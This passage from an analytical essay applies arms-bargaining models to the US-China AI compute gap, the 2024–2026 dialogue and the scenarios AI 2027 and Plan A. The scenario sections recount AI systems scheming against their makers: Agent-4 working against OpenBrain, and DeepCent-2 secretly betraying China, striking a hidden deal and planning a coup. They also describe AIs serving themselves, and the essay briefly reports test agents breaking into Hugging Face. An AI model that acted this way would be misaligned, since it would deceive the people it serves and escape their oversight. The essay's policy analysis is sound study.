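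[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)] × *S* ≥ *qG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, since A will find out if B succeeds and may find out if B fails. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 0.2, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *S* is 30. Cheating is worth 18, and A needs at least a 50 percent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If satellites provide only a 30 percent chance, B must admit inspectors. But the more the inspectors see, the better A would do in a war or a race. If A would rather exploit what it had learned than keep the treaty once detection passed 40 percent, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. If that threshold were 70 percent, any detection chance from 50 to 70 percent would work.

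Which side is ahead can change these numbers, but parity does not remove the problem. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether B was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. But the model assumes that both sides know everything except whether B is secretly arming. In the bargaining model, if two rivals each expect to win the race, there may be no deal for inspectors to verify.

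They test the argument in three settings. The most striking is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office meant to hide those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved these sensitive sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

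Between the world wars, governments limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain did not want inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and a minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that inspections would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

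Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the Cold War SALT talks, after a proposed freeze had failed in 1964, to better satellites. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own soil. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the details of other missiles.

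The interwar comparison is the most convincing, because the same governments limited one kind of weapon and not another in the same years. The SALT comparison is weaker, because Soviet parity in launchers could explain the change just as well as satellites can. Ease of counting was not always enough to produce a limit, since the Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which were also large ships.

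Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but the figure is not an estimate of how much spending the inspection problem caused.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) adds a reason the chance of a deal can change while the military balance stays the same. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, some between equal rivals and some between very unequal ones, and argues that political upheaval in one country makes agreement more likely. A government that is sure its enemy will cheat has no reason to negotiate. A new leader or unrest makes it less sure, so it may take the risk if it can get strict inspections. This explanation fits the agreements reached after Gorbachev took power better than the number of missiles on each side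 does.

Negotiators may be wrong to insist on equality if it is neither enough for a deal nor always necessary. Egel and Vaynman recommend that the United States seriously consider agreements in which each side gives up something different. They argue that Washington and Moscow disagree about which weapons make them safer, so limiting the same weapons on both sides may not be the best trade. New START already let each side choose its own mix of missiles and bombers under a common ceiling. Egel and Vaynman would also consider limits on American missile defences, which US negotiators have treated as non-negotiable. They support these ideas with examples but do not test whether unequal agreements are easier to reach or last longer.

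### The problem of selecting on success

Researchers find signed treaties much more easily than failed talks, and this can make any condition look helpful. Suppose a study finds 20 treaties, 15 of them between level rivals. Researchers can't tell from this whether parity helped unless they also know how many attempts failed, both between level rivals and between unequal ones. If there were 80 attempts in all and 60 were between level rivals, a quarter of the attempts succeeded whether the rivals were level or not. If only 30 of the 80 were between level rivals, half of those succeeded, compared with a tenth of the rest.

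Lippert and Becker deliberately left out proposals and failed talks. They argue that nobody can know what terms an unfinished negotiation would have reached, and that the number of agreements rivals might have made is almost endless. This is reasonable for a study of treaty terms, but their results cannot show whether danger or a lack of money makes a treaty more likely. LaMar's two cases have the same limitation, because both bargains succeeded.

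Bonin includes periods without agreements, but he does not separate governments that tried and failed from those that never tried. He codes Johnson and Mao as 0, and would give the same score to two leaders who negotiated for five years and then gave up. Coe and Vaynman include attempts that failed, but they chose their cases for variety rather than as a sample of all talks.

The date at which researchers measure parity can also distort their results. Bonin's score for Nixon and Brezhnev averages the years from 1969 to 1974, so it includes two years after they signed SALT. The score is a perfect 1.0, although the Soviet Union went from well behind in launchers to well ahead during those years. The ratio also does not show which side was gaining. A treaty can create the parity that seems to explain it. American and Russian forces were level after 1991 partly because earlier agreements had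 set equal ceilings.

None of these researchers systematically measured what each government expected to happen without a deal. Some records of those expectations exist, such as the CIA's projections of Soviet launchers. Comparing such forecasts across successful and failed talks would be a much better test of how fear of falling behind affects governments' willingness to accept limits than counting weapons on the day of signing.

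## The compute gap and US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States leads China in AI, as it does in nuclear warheads. Its lead is very large in compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems), but a matter of months in the quality of the best models. Between 2024 and 2026 the two governments went from a failed meeting in Geneva to a regular dialogue, while Washington loosened some of the controls that limit China's compute and tightened others.

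### Two different gaps

The United States and China together hold 90 percent of the world's frontier computing power, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. An 11-to-1 split of the 90 percent would give the United States 82.5 percent of the world total and China 7.5 percent. This is only a rough guide, and China's present share is probably larger, since the estimate assumes stricter controls. Even at 3 to 1, the United States would have about two thirds of the world's frontier compute.

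The gap in new production is even wider. Anthropic also cites a forecast, based on the two companies' product plans, that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures are not national shares, because they leave out installed chips and all other chipmakers, and Nvidia also sells to non-American customers. They do show which way the balance is moving. In a hypothetical case, one country has 100 units of compute and adds 50 in a year, while its rival has 20 and adds 2. The ratio between them rises from 5 to 1 to almost 7 to 1.

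Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2026, though it called such estimates uncertain. The lag is shorter than the gap in compute might suggest, partly because the compute used for the best models grows quickly. If, for illustration, it quadrupled every year, a lab with a quarter of its rival's compute would reach any given scale one year later, and a lab with an eleventh would reach it about 21 months later. Better methods shorten the wait, because a lab needs less compute each year to match an older model. National totals are also a poor guide to the compute used in any single training run. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and a Chinese lab could put a larger share of its own into training.

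Chinese labs also benefit from other people's work. Some of the largest, including Baidu, have adopted open-source code that Anthropic's developers wrote to govern how AI agents communicate. Most Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so their competitors can build on them, although Anthropic thinks the top Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private. Anthropic most emphasizes distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and accuses Chinese labs of distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but the accusation, if true, would help explain how labs with so little compute stay so close to American ones.

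If copying explains much of the short lag, China can stay close behind the United States without being about to overtake it, because a lab can only copy what another lab has already built. The choice of measure would also matter in any negotiation, since a freeze on compute might lock in a gap of several to one, while a freeze on model capabilities would lock in a gap of some months.

### How export controls sustain the gap

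The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic credits three successive administrations with this policy. The equipment controls matter most in the long run. Chinese chipmakers have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits, and they cannot make large quantities of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need.

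Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, report that prosecutors in Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with misrepresenting the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of tender documents that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They note that Claude largely wrote this part of their article. Renting the chips was the harder problem for Washington, because a Chinese lab could use chips in a third country without importing any.

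On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese entities' rental of computing power through new curbs that cover advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Executives at leading Chinese labs had already said they worried that a lack of compute would leave China further behind, according to Anthropic. That is fairly direct evidence of what a follower expects, though companies that want chips have some reason to sound worried.

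The United States has also loosened some controls. In May 2025 it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on chip exports, two days before the rule was to take effect, as Dodge and Hochberg note. China can still buy some American chips under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced of these was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". The low number of orders gives some support to critics who think controls push China towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's chipmaking effort threatens the American lead, and points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes before the controls began.

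The United States also restricted AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its two most capable systems, Fable and Mythos, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in mid-July it still limited Mythos to approved American users.

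### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China meeting on AI went badly. The United States sent a team of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign-policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because of this mismatch.

The Economist goes further, reporting that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its export controls on advanced chips. It cites people familiar with the talks but does not identify them or give their nationality. Its account fits the drift into trade that MacCarthy and Schonander describe, but Chinese participants might have described the meeting differently.

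If the report is right, China wanted the policy that kept it behind to end before it would talk about safety. Kosygin had similarly tied missile talks to other disputes, in Vietnam and the Middle East, but China's condition concerned the balance in AI itself.

Later in 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither leader made this restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it was a good idea anyway, and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. In October 2025 Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, to "work together" on AI.

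### Beijing, May 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems, but did not include any Chinese institutions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later, on 14 and 15 May.

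Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue", without naming a particular danger.

Each side had wanted a different kind of forum. China had been calling for a United Nations body on AI since soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and its diplomats had suggested a pause in development. American officials preferred to deal with China directly, partly because they considered its freely available models a particular source of risk. The summit produced the direct talks the Americans favoured, but no pause. In July MacCarthy and Schonander were still discussing what the dialogue should cover and whom each country should send.

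### Washington, September 2026

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first session took place during trade talks in the United States. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

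Xi's state visit followed from Wednesday to Friday that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The next exchange was due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up the incident channel, which began as an American proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence".

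Neither government defined an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Ben Berkowitz, Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Two months later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to keep the relationship stable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

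Both governments also made clear that they had conceded little. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Beijing, Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

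### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". According to a summary of CNBC's report *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. The curbs on rented chips came six days after Bessent's remarks.

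Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed, more specifically, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

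This understanding goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vague. "Major" could exclude most drone strikes, and a human could be "involved" by approving a list of targets in a few seconds. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The news aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the public statements contain no such rules.

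Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting did not settle the dispute over chips. No public report of a separate session of the AI dialogue had appeared by early December, though both governments had scheduled one for November. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which Caixin published on 24 November, still carried a note that the next session was due that month. Officials may have met quietly, or counted the discussions around the summit as the session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

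None of these meetings produced a cap on either country's compute, the size of its training runs or what its models can do, and neither government had accepted one as of early December 2026. The military understanding restricts how commanders may use AI, but both countries can comply with it without slowing their AI development.

In the bargaining model, a leader and a follower can both agree to exchange test methods and open a hotline however wide the gap between them, because these steps hardly change either side's share of power. The Soviet Union agreed to missile talks in 1968 but kept building launchers for years afterwards. The events of 2026 are therefore better evidence of why rivals talk than of when they accept limits.

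### Whether the American lead makes talks possible

Anthropic argues that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed when the United States "maintains a large capabilities advantage". It says a large lead would increase American influence over safety in China and elsewhere. A close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

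The argument about haste is plausible, because a company that is two years ahead can spend three months on tests and stay ahead, while a company that is three months ahead would lose its whole lead. But American companies may not use the extra time, because they also compete with one another, and a lead over China gives none of them a reason to wait for the others. An American government that expects its lead to grow may also see less need for a treaty.

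It is harder to see why the American lead would make China more willing to reach an agreement. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a country that has superior technology. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have left its officials wary of deals that might slow their development or keep them in second place. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva meeting failed. Its lead may have been too small then to have the effect Anthropic describes, but almost any failure could be explained that way.

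American officials have mostly described the lead as something to protect. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In April he had told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over". An official who believes that might well agree to a hotline but would be unlikely to give up any of the lead.

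### Whether China talks because it is behind

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China wants arms control for AI partly because it trails in models and hardware. They say China would gain a "net advantage" by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. They also expect China to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to the rules. They conclude that Washington should reject limits and act unilaterally to deny China technology.

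*AI Dialogue with China: Talk, But Don't Sign Anything*, which the think tank R Street published shortly before the Beijing summit, reaches a similar conclusion without making the same claim about Chinese motives. It welcomes talks but warns that if the United States restrained its companies, other countries could catch up. It also argues that inspectors could not tell a lawful AI project from a forbidden one, whereas governments could measure the tonnage of battleships.

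China's support for a pause and a UN body fits the Cold War pattern in which the lagging side proposed to ban new weapons, but its behaviour in Geneva fits less well. A government that mainly wanted to slow its rival should have been eager to discuss safety, but according to The Economist, China demanded chips first. A general pause could also leave China permanently behind. China would gain most from a rule that binds the United States while leaving China free to catch up, either because the rule is unequal or because China breaks it. Dodge and Hochberg assume that China would break the rule, but it has little opportunity to do so under the 2026 dialogue, which does not oblige either country to slow down.

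Chinese officials give other reasons. Guo called the dialogue "integral" to a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, said at an event in the US Capitol in April that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suspects that such concern is a performance meant to make the Americans look bad. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. That casts doubt on how much the labs care about safety, but a government can worry about a danger before its companies do. The Economist also suggests that Chinese labs may lack the time and money for tests.

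### Whether both sides took fright

MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks. The Beijing summit followed within weeks, which supports their view. The Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to regulation until then, but by May it was considering ordering government vetting of new models. Chinese state media were somewhat sceptical at first but later acknowledged the model's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. Its full title adds that the two leaders should not be counted out either.

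In between, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and said the labs could slow down whenever they liked. He named runaway agents among the risks he wanted to discuss with China, which suggests that by September the fear was about more than hackers.

Mythos gave China reason to fear both the technology and falling behind, which makes the two fears hard to separate. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst whom Anthropic quotes said that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had brought out a Gatling gun. The remark was as much about China's position relative to the United States as about the danger. For Americans, the same model was evidence of both a new risk and a lead worth keeping.

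Better relations also played a part. Trump and Xi had promised to cooperate on AI before Mythos existed, and officials held the first session under an arrangement for trade talks. Looser chip controls may have helped too. Washington had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule by the time the talks resumed, and its willingness to license the H200 may have made it easier for Beijing to set aside its reported 2024 demand. The two governments probably discussed AI out of fear and used the trade truce as an opportunity to do so. The public record does not show how much the fear or the truce mattered to Xi.

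Analysts disagree about how far to take the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to exchange test methods and ways of reducing risk without bargaining over either. They would keep chip controls out of the talks and reject any deal that trades better chips for limits on China's open models. Chris McGuire, another former Biden administration official, also wants to keep the controls separate, but thinks safety agreements should place some constraints on China and modest ones on the United States. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for uses such as cyber operations and biology.

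Even the modest version could be difficult because, as Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out, data for monitoring safety is hard to distinguish from data that helps a lab build better models. The two countries could agree on common tests and keep the results to themselves. That would protect their secrets, but each would have to take the other's word. Sharing and checking results would probably require inspections, or reports on data-centre activity to a neutral international body. Ding expects serious progress only after a tragic accident, as happened with chemical plants after Bhopal and nuclear reactors after Chernobyl.

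## AI scenarios in which the compute gap leads to a deal

By December 2026, talks between the United States and China had produced no limits on AI development. Several writers have imagined how limits might come about, in scenarios that run years into the future. The writers have to decide who makes the first offer, what it contains and why the other side accepts, and readers can compare those choices with earlier arms talks. The scenarios cannot show that a deal is likely, because their writers choose what every government does.

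*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month forecast of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2026 the group released a second scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast.

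*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises but does not report how often the players struck a deal or how large the compute gap was when they did. The exercises therefore add little separate evidence about when rivals negotiate.

### *AI 2027*: the follower asks and the leader refuses

The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, whose models take over more and more of the work of AI research. The story expresses the resulting speedup as a multiplier, where 10 means that a company improves its methods ten times as fast as it would without AI help.

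| Date in the story | Compute | Models | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China has 12% of the world total | DeepCent six months behind | Merges its AI research, debates action against Taiwan | Has export controls in place |
| August 2027 | US companies 70%, China 10% | DeepCent two months behind, multipliers of 25 and 10 | Seeks an arms control treaty | Rebuffs it, tightens export controls |
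| December 2027 | OpenBrain 50%, China about 10% | Roughly level | Seeks a mutual slowdown, considers war | Agrees to nothing, tightens controls again |
| February 2028 | OpenBrain far ahead | Multipliers of 200 and 150 | Makes vague threats of war | Chooses to race |
| July 2028 | United States ahead | United States ahead | DeepCent's AI offers a private bargain | OpenBrain's AI accepts |

China's share falls even though its stock of chips is growing quickly. According to a note in *AI 2027*, the country has the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips in mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. It smuggles some, buys others legally and makes the rest. The gap between the models narrows because Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027.

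By August both governments believe that a few months' lead in AI could decide a war. American diplomats sketch a treaty, and AI 2027 notes that large data centres are hard to hide. But American officials prefer to extend their country's lead. They draw up plans to seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. They also ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. China, which expects the gap to grow, approaches American diplomats about a treaty, without success.

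This is the case in the bargaining model where the leader is pulling away and thinks it loses little by racing. The real dialogue that began in 2026 avoided the problem because it did not require either government to slow down.

The story's events in December 2027 are a better test of the idea that parity makes talks possible. OpenBrain has caught its latest model, Agent-4, working against it, and has gone back to a weaker design that thinks in readable English. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and the two countries' models are now about equally capable. But the American government has pooled most of the country's usable compute in OpenBrain, so both sides expect the United States to pull ahead again. China wants a mutual slowdown, but the two governments fail to agree on one.

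*AI 2027* blames this failure on politics. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the available ways of checking compliance. One way is to switch the chips off and send inspectors to confirm it. Each side would assume the other had hidden some chips, but a secret cluster with 5 percent of the old compute could do research at only about 5 percent of the old speed. Another way is to fit the chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing, so that both countries could keep using them.

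Better inspection would probably not have been enough to secure a deal. An American government that expects to win the race because it has five times as much compute has reason to refuse an equal slowdown, even with a rival it trusts. In February OpenBrain's AI gives the president three choices: hold back and let China overtake, race hard, or compromise on terms that give each side most of what it wants. He chooses to race, reasoning that China may not go to war and that, if it does, there will probably be time for a deal before the war turns nuclear.

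By then OpenBrain also has models that it believes it can trust. Racing therefore looks less dangerous to the Americans, and in the bargaining model this makes them less willing to stop. So progress on safety can weaken the leader's interest in a safety agreement, at least if the leader makes that progress first.

### A bargain between two AIs

The deal comes in July 2028, in the more hopeful of the story's two endings. DeepCent's AI, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts its American counterpart, Safer-4, and admits that it does not care about China and wants to gather resources and do research forever. The two AIs divide up outer space, and Safer-4 gets most of it because the American side is stronger. In exchange for an extra few percent, DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government if it wants to.

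The AIs then write a public treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. To enforce it, they design Consensus-1, a new AI built above all to uphold the terms, and chips that can run nothing else. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither can gain by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the AI running on its own chips.

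The deal in *AI 2027* resembles Japan's acceptance of a smaller share in 1922. Unlike real negotiators, though, the AIs are not hindered by rival forecasts or bluffing, because they set their shares by something more like a game-theoretic calculation than a negotiation. They can also bind their successors, which no government can do.

China does not really accept the bargain, because its leaders sign the public treaty on the advice of an AI that has betrayed them, while Safer-4 tells the White House everything. Around 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. Even a fairly drafted treaty would be worthless to the weaker power if its negotiator worked for someone else.

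This deal depends on both governments having already handed their judgement to AIs. The compute gap affects how the AIs divide the gains, but it doesn't bring the two governments to agreement in 2027, when people are still deciding. In the story's other ending, in which the American AI is also disloyal, the two sides' AIs also create a Consensus-1, which serves the AIs instead of either country. AI 2027 does not recommend either ending.

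### *Plan A*: the leader offers a tie

In *Plan A*, the United States proposes the deal even though it is ahead. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review from 2026 that quotes the scenario, the United States has a "significant lead" over China in capabilities in 2029, and a compute advantage that will widen that lead. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and some of *Plan A*, describes how the deal begins. Several frightening advances convince American officials that they are losing control of AI, but analysts warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. The president therefore proposes joint regulation, and China agrees.

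The scenario's one large liberty is that the United States makes only good decisions. Other countries have to behave believably, and may try to thwart the Americans. China accepts the deal partly because its leaders also think that AI is moving too fast, is disrupting society and might threaten human survival. Alexander adds that they are losing, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

The main terms are:

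- **Chips.** The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The authors think they could find 98.5 percent of them. Almost all go into secure data centres that both countries can audit.
- **Capabilities.** Companies go on training models, but under a common ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.
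- **Research.** Companies publish how they train their models, so others can catch up.
- **Reversal.** If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it get destroyed, so that neither side can restart the race with far more compute than before.

The agreement has to cover economic growth as well as AI. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would increase ninefold in ten years. Both countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that everyone can monitor.

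In the bargaining model, China would accept a deal that left the two countries tied, because it expects to fall further behind in a race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 70 of the two countries' 100 points of AI power and both expect it to reach 90 if they race. A tie would give China 50 points instead of 10. It would also leave the United States with 50 instead of 90, so the United States should agree only if it would give up at least 40 points to avoid the race. A freeze at the present balance would require it to give up only 20, and China would still have 30 points instead of 10.

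So a follower that believed it was losing might settle for much less than a tie. The authors have other reasons to want a tie. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said he wants other companies and countries to reach the frontier so that no president or small group of executives controls all the most powerful AI. He expects this to happen naturally once research slows and becomes public.

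The deal therefore depends on the leader fearing what it is building. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on their makers. He also worries that whoever controls superintelligence could end American democracy. When Rodriguez asked him to compare the plan with nuclear diplomacy, he said both involve a leading power "sort of restraining itself", but that nuclear weapons are much less dangerous to the country that owns them.

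The ABM Treaty is some evidence that the side that is ahead will accept equal limits, but American officials wanted that treaty because they feared losing the race. The president in *Plan A* expects to win the AI race and gives up the prize because it is dangerous. None of the earlier American or Soviet leaders had to make that choice on such a scale.

Reversal also protects the leader less than it seems to. It could roughly restore the two countries' old balance of compute, but China would keep what it had learned from years of published American research.

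### The authors' own odds

The authors do not expect their plan to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a range of 3 to 15 percent among individual authors, which may apply only to the exact plan. He adds that they estimate about a 48 percent chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together these figures imply a roughly 2 to 10 percent chance that the two countries sign such a deal and it is still in good order a decade later.

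By the time of the interview, Kokotajlo had changed his mind and thought the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese labs rely heavily on American advances, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, the warning that persuades the fictional president to seek a deal is exaggerated, and the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead.

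Regulating first could also weaken the American bargaining position, as officials in 1970 feared losing Safeguard would do. If the United States had already slowed down, China would have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for a slowdown. It might still want a treaty to make the slowdown permanent, since a later president could reverse a domestic rule.

### Whether Washington would consent

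Friedman mainly objects that two countries can share a danger and still disagree about which of them should be stronger. He thinks *Plan A* attracts China by offering it American research, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. He concludes that "verification cannot create a bargaining range" when one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

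This argument is right about verification, but it does not rule out a bargaining range. Whether one exists depends on how much each government would sacrifice to avoid the race. If American leaders put the danger as high as Kokotajlo does, they could accept a tie and still think they had gained. Friedman's objection is strongest against the assumption that they will come to share that view. He calls this an "awakening" theory of politics, because it treats disagreement as a lack of information. A government could understand the danger and still prefer to race.

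The president would also need the consent of the private companies that own the laboratories and data centres, of Congress, which controls the money, and, for a formal treaty, of the Senate. A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians will connect AI with China, since most of them treat the two as separate problems. The same reader thinks a frightened government would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to negotiate. *AI 2027* describes something close to such a takeover, which strengthens the American side and does not make it more willing to make a deal.

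A draft international agreement from November 2025, which would delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely, depends on the same assumption. Its drafters admit that it would give up the American technological lead and some useful AI capabilities, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They still support it because they think a race to superintelligence would be riskier. But an American official who is less worried about that danger would see the agreement as accepting a large, certain loss to avoid an uncertain one.

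A more modest proposal would leave the compute gap roughly where it is. A reader of a critique by the research group Forethought agrees that *Plan A* would empower China, and asks how the two governments could agree to preserve the present balance of power. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement discuss a variant that would restrict the supply of new chips and rely less on slowing research. A strict enough cap on chips would act much like a freeze on compute. Such a cap would be easier to defend in Washington, but China would have to accept staying behind in hardware, a position similar to the one the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

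### What the deal leaves undecided

The review *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that *Plan A* explains how each country would watch and punish the other but not how they would settle a dispute. It quotes an episode that *Plan A* sets in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning on the job. American regulators think it is too dangerous, and Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents discuss it by phone: "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

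Under the plan, each country builds its new data centres where the other can destroy them. Friedman's examples are Chinese centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A government that destroyed its rival's centres would expect to lose its own. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. The reviewer thinks governments would hesitate to sign such an open-ended agreement because the ultimate sanction is so severe.

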